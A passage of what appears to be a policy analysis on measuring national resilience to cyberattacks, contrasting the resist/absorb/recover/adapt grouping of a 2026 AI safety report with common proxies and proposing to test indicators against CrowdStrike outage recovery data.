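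The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts, groups measures differently, into those that resist a shock, absorb it, help society recover, or adapt society to the next one. Its example of a recovery measure for cyberattacks is restoring systems from offline backups. The report acknowledges that one measure can belong to several groups and that there is little evidence on how well any of these measures work against AI risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws on the Safety Report and makes institutions' ability to recover from disruption a research goal, citing the Australian trial's framework.

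The four groups are easier to test than the framework's three, because each corresponds to a different phase of an attack.

| Group | Common proxy | What to measure instead |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Share of accounts that need a second proof of identity | How many critical systems hired attackers can reach |
| Absorb | A written plan for isolation | Days in isolation above the minimum service level |
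| Recover | Number of professionals; existence of backups | Time to minimum viable service, and the share still down after 14 days |
| Adapt | A national strategy | Change in recovery time when operators repeat the same test |

Isolation and restoring from backup are in different groups, so a country could do well on one and badly on the other, and an overall score would not show the difference.

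Few countries could afford to measure recovery times at thousands of small clinics, so they will still need some indicators. Researchers could inexpensively check whether the indicators predict recovery by using data from the CrowdStrike outage. Archived internet scans could be used to estimate how long hospitals in each country were down, and whether countries that scored better on the indicators recovered sooner. The comparison should include only hospitals that the faulty update hit, because otherwise a country where few hospitals use CrowdStrike would look resilient. Even a strong result would apply only to faults with a known fix. Checking whether the indicators predict recovery from attacks would require data from a national exercise.
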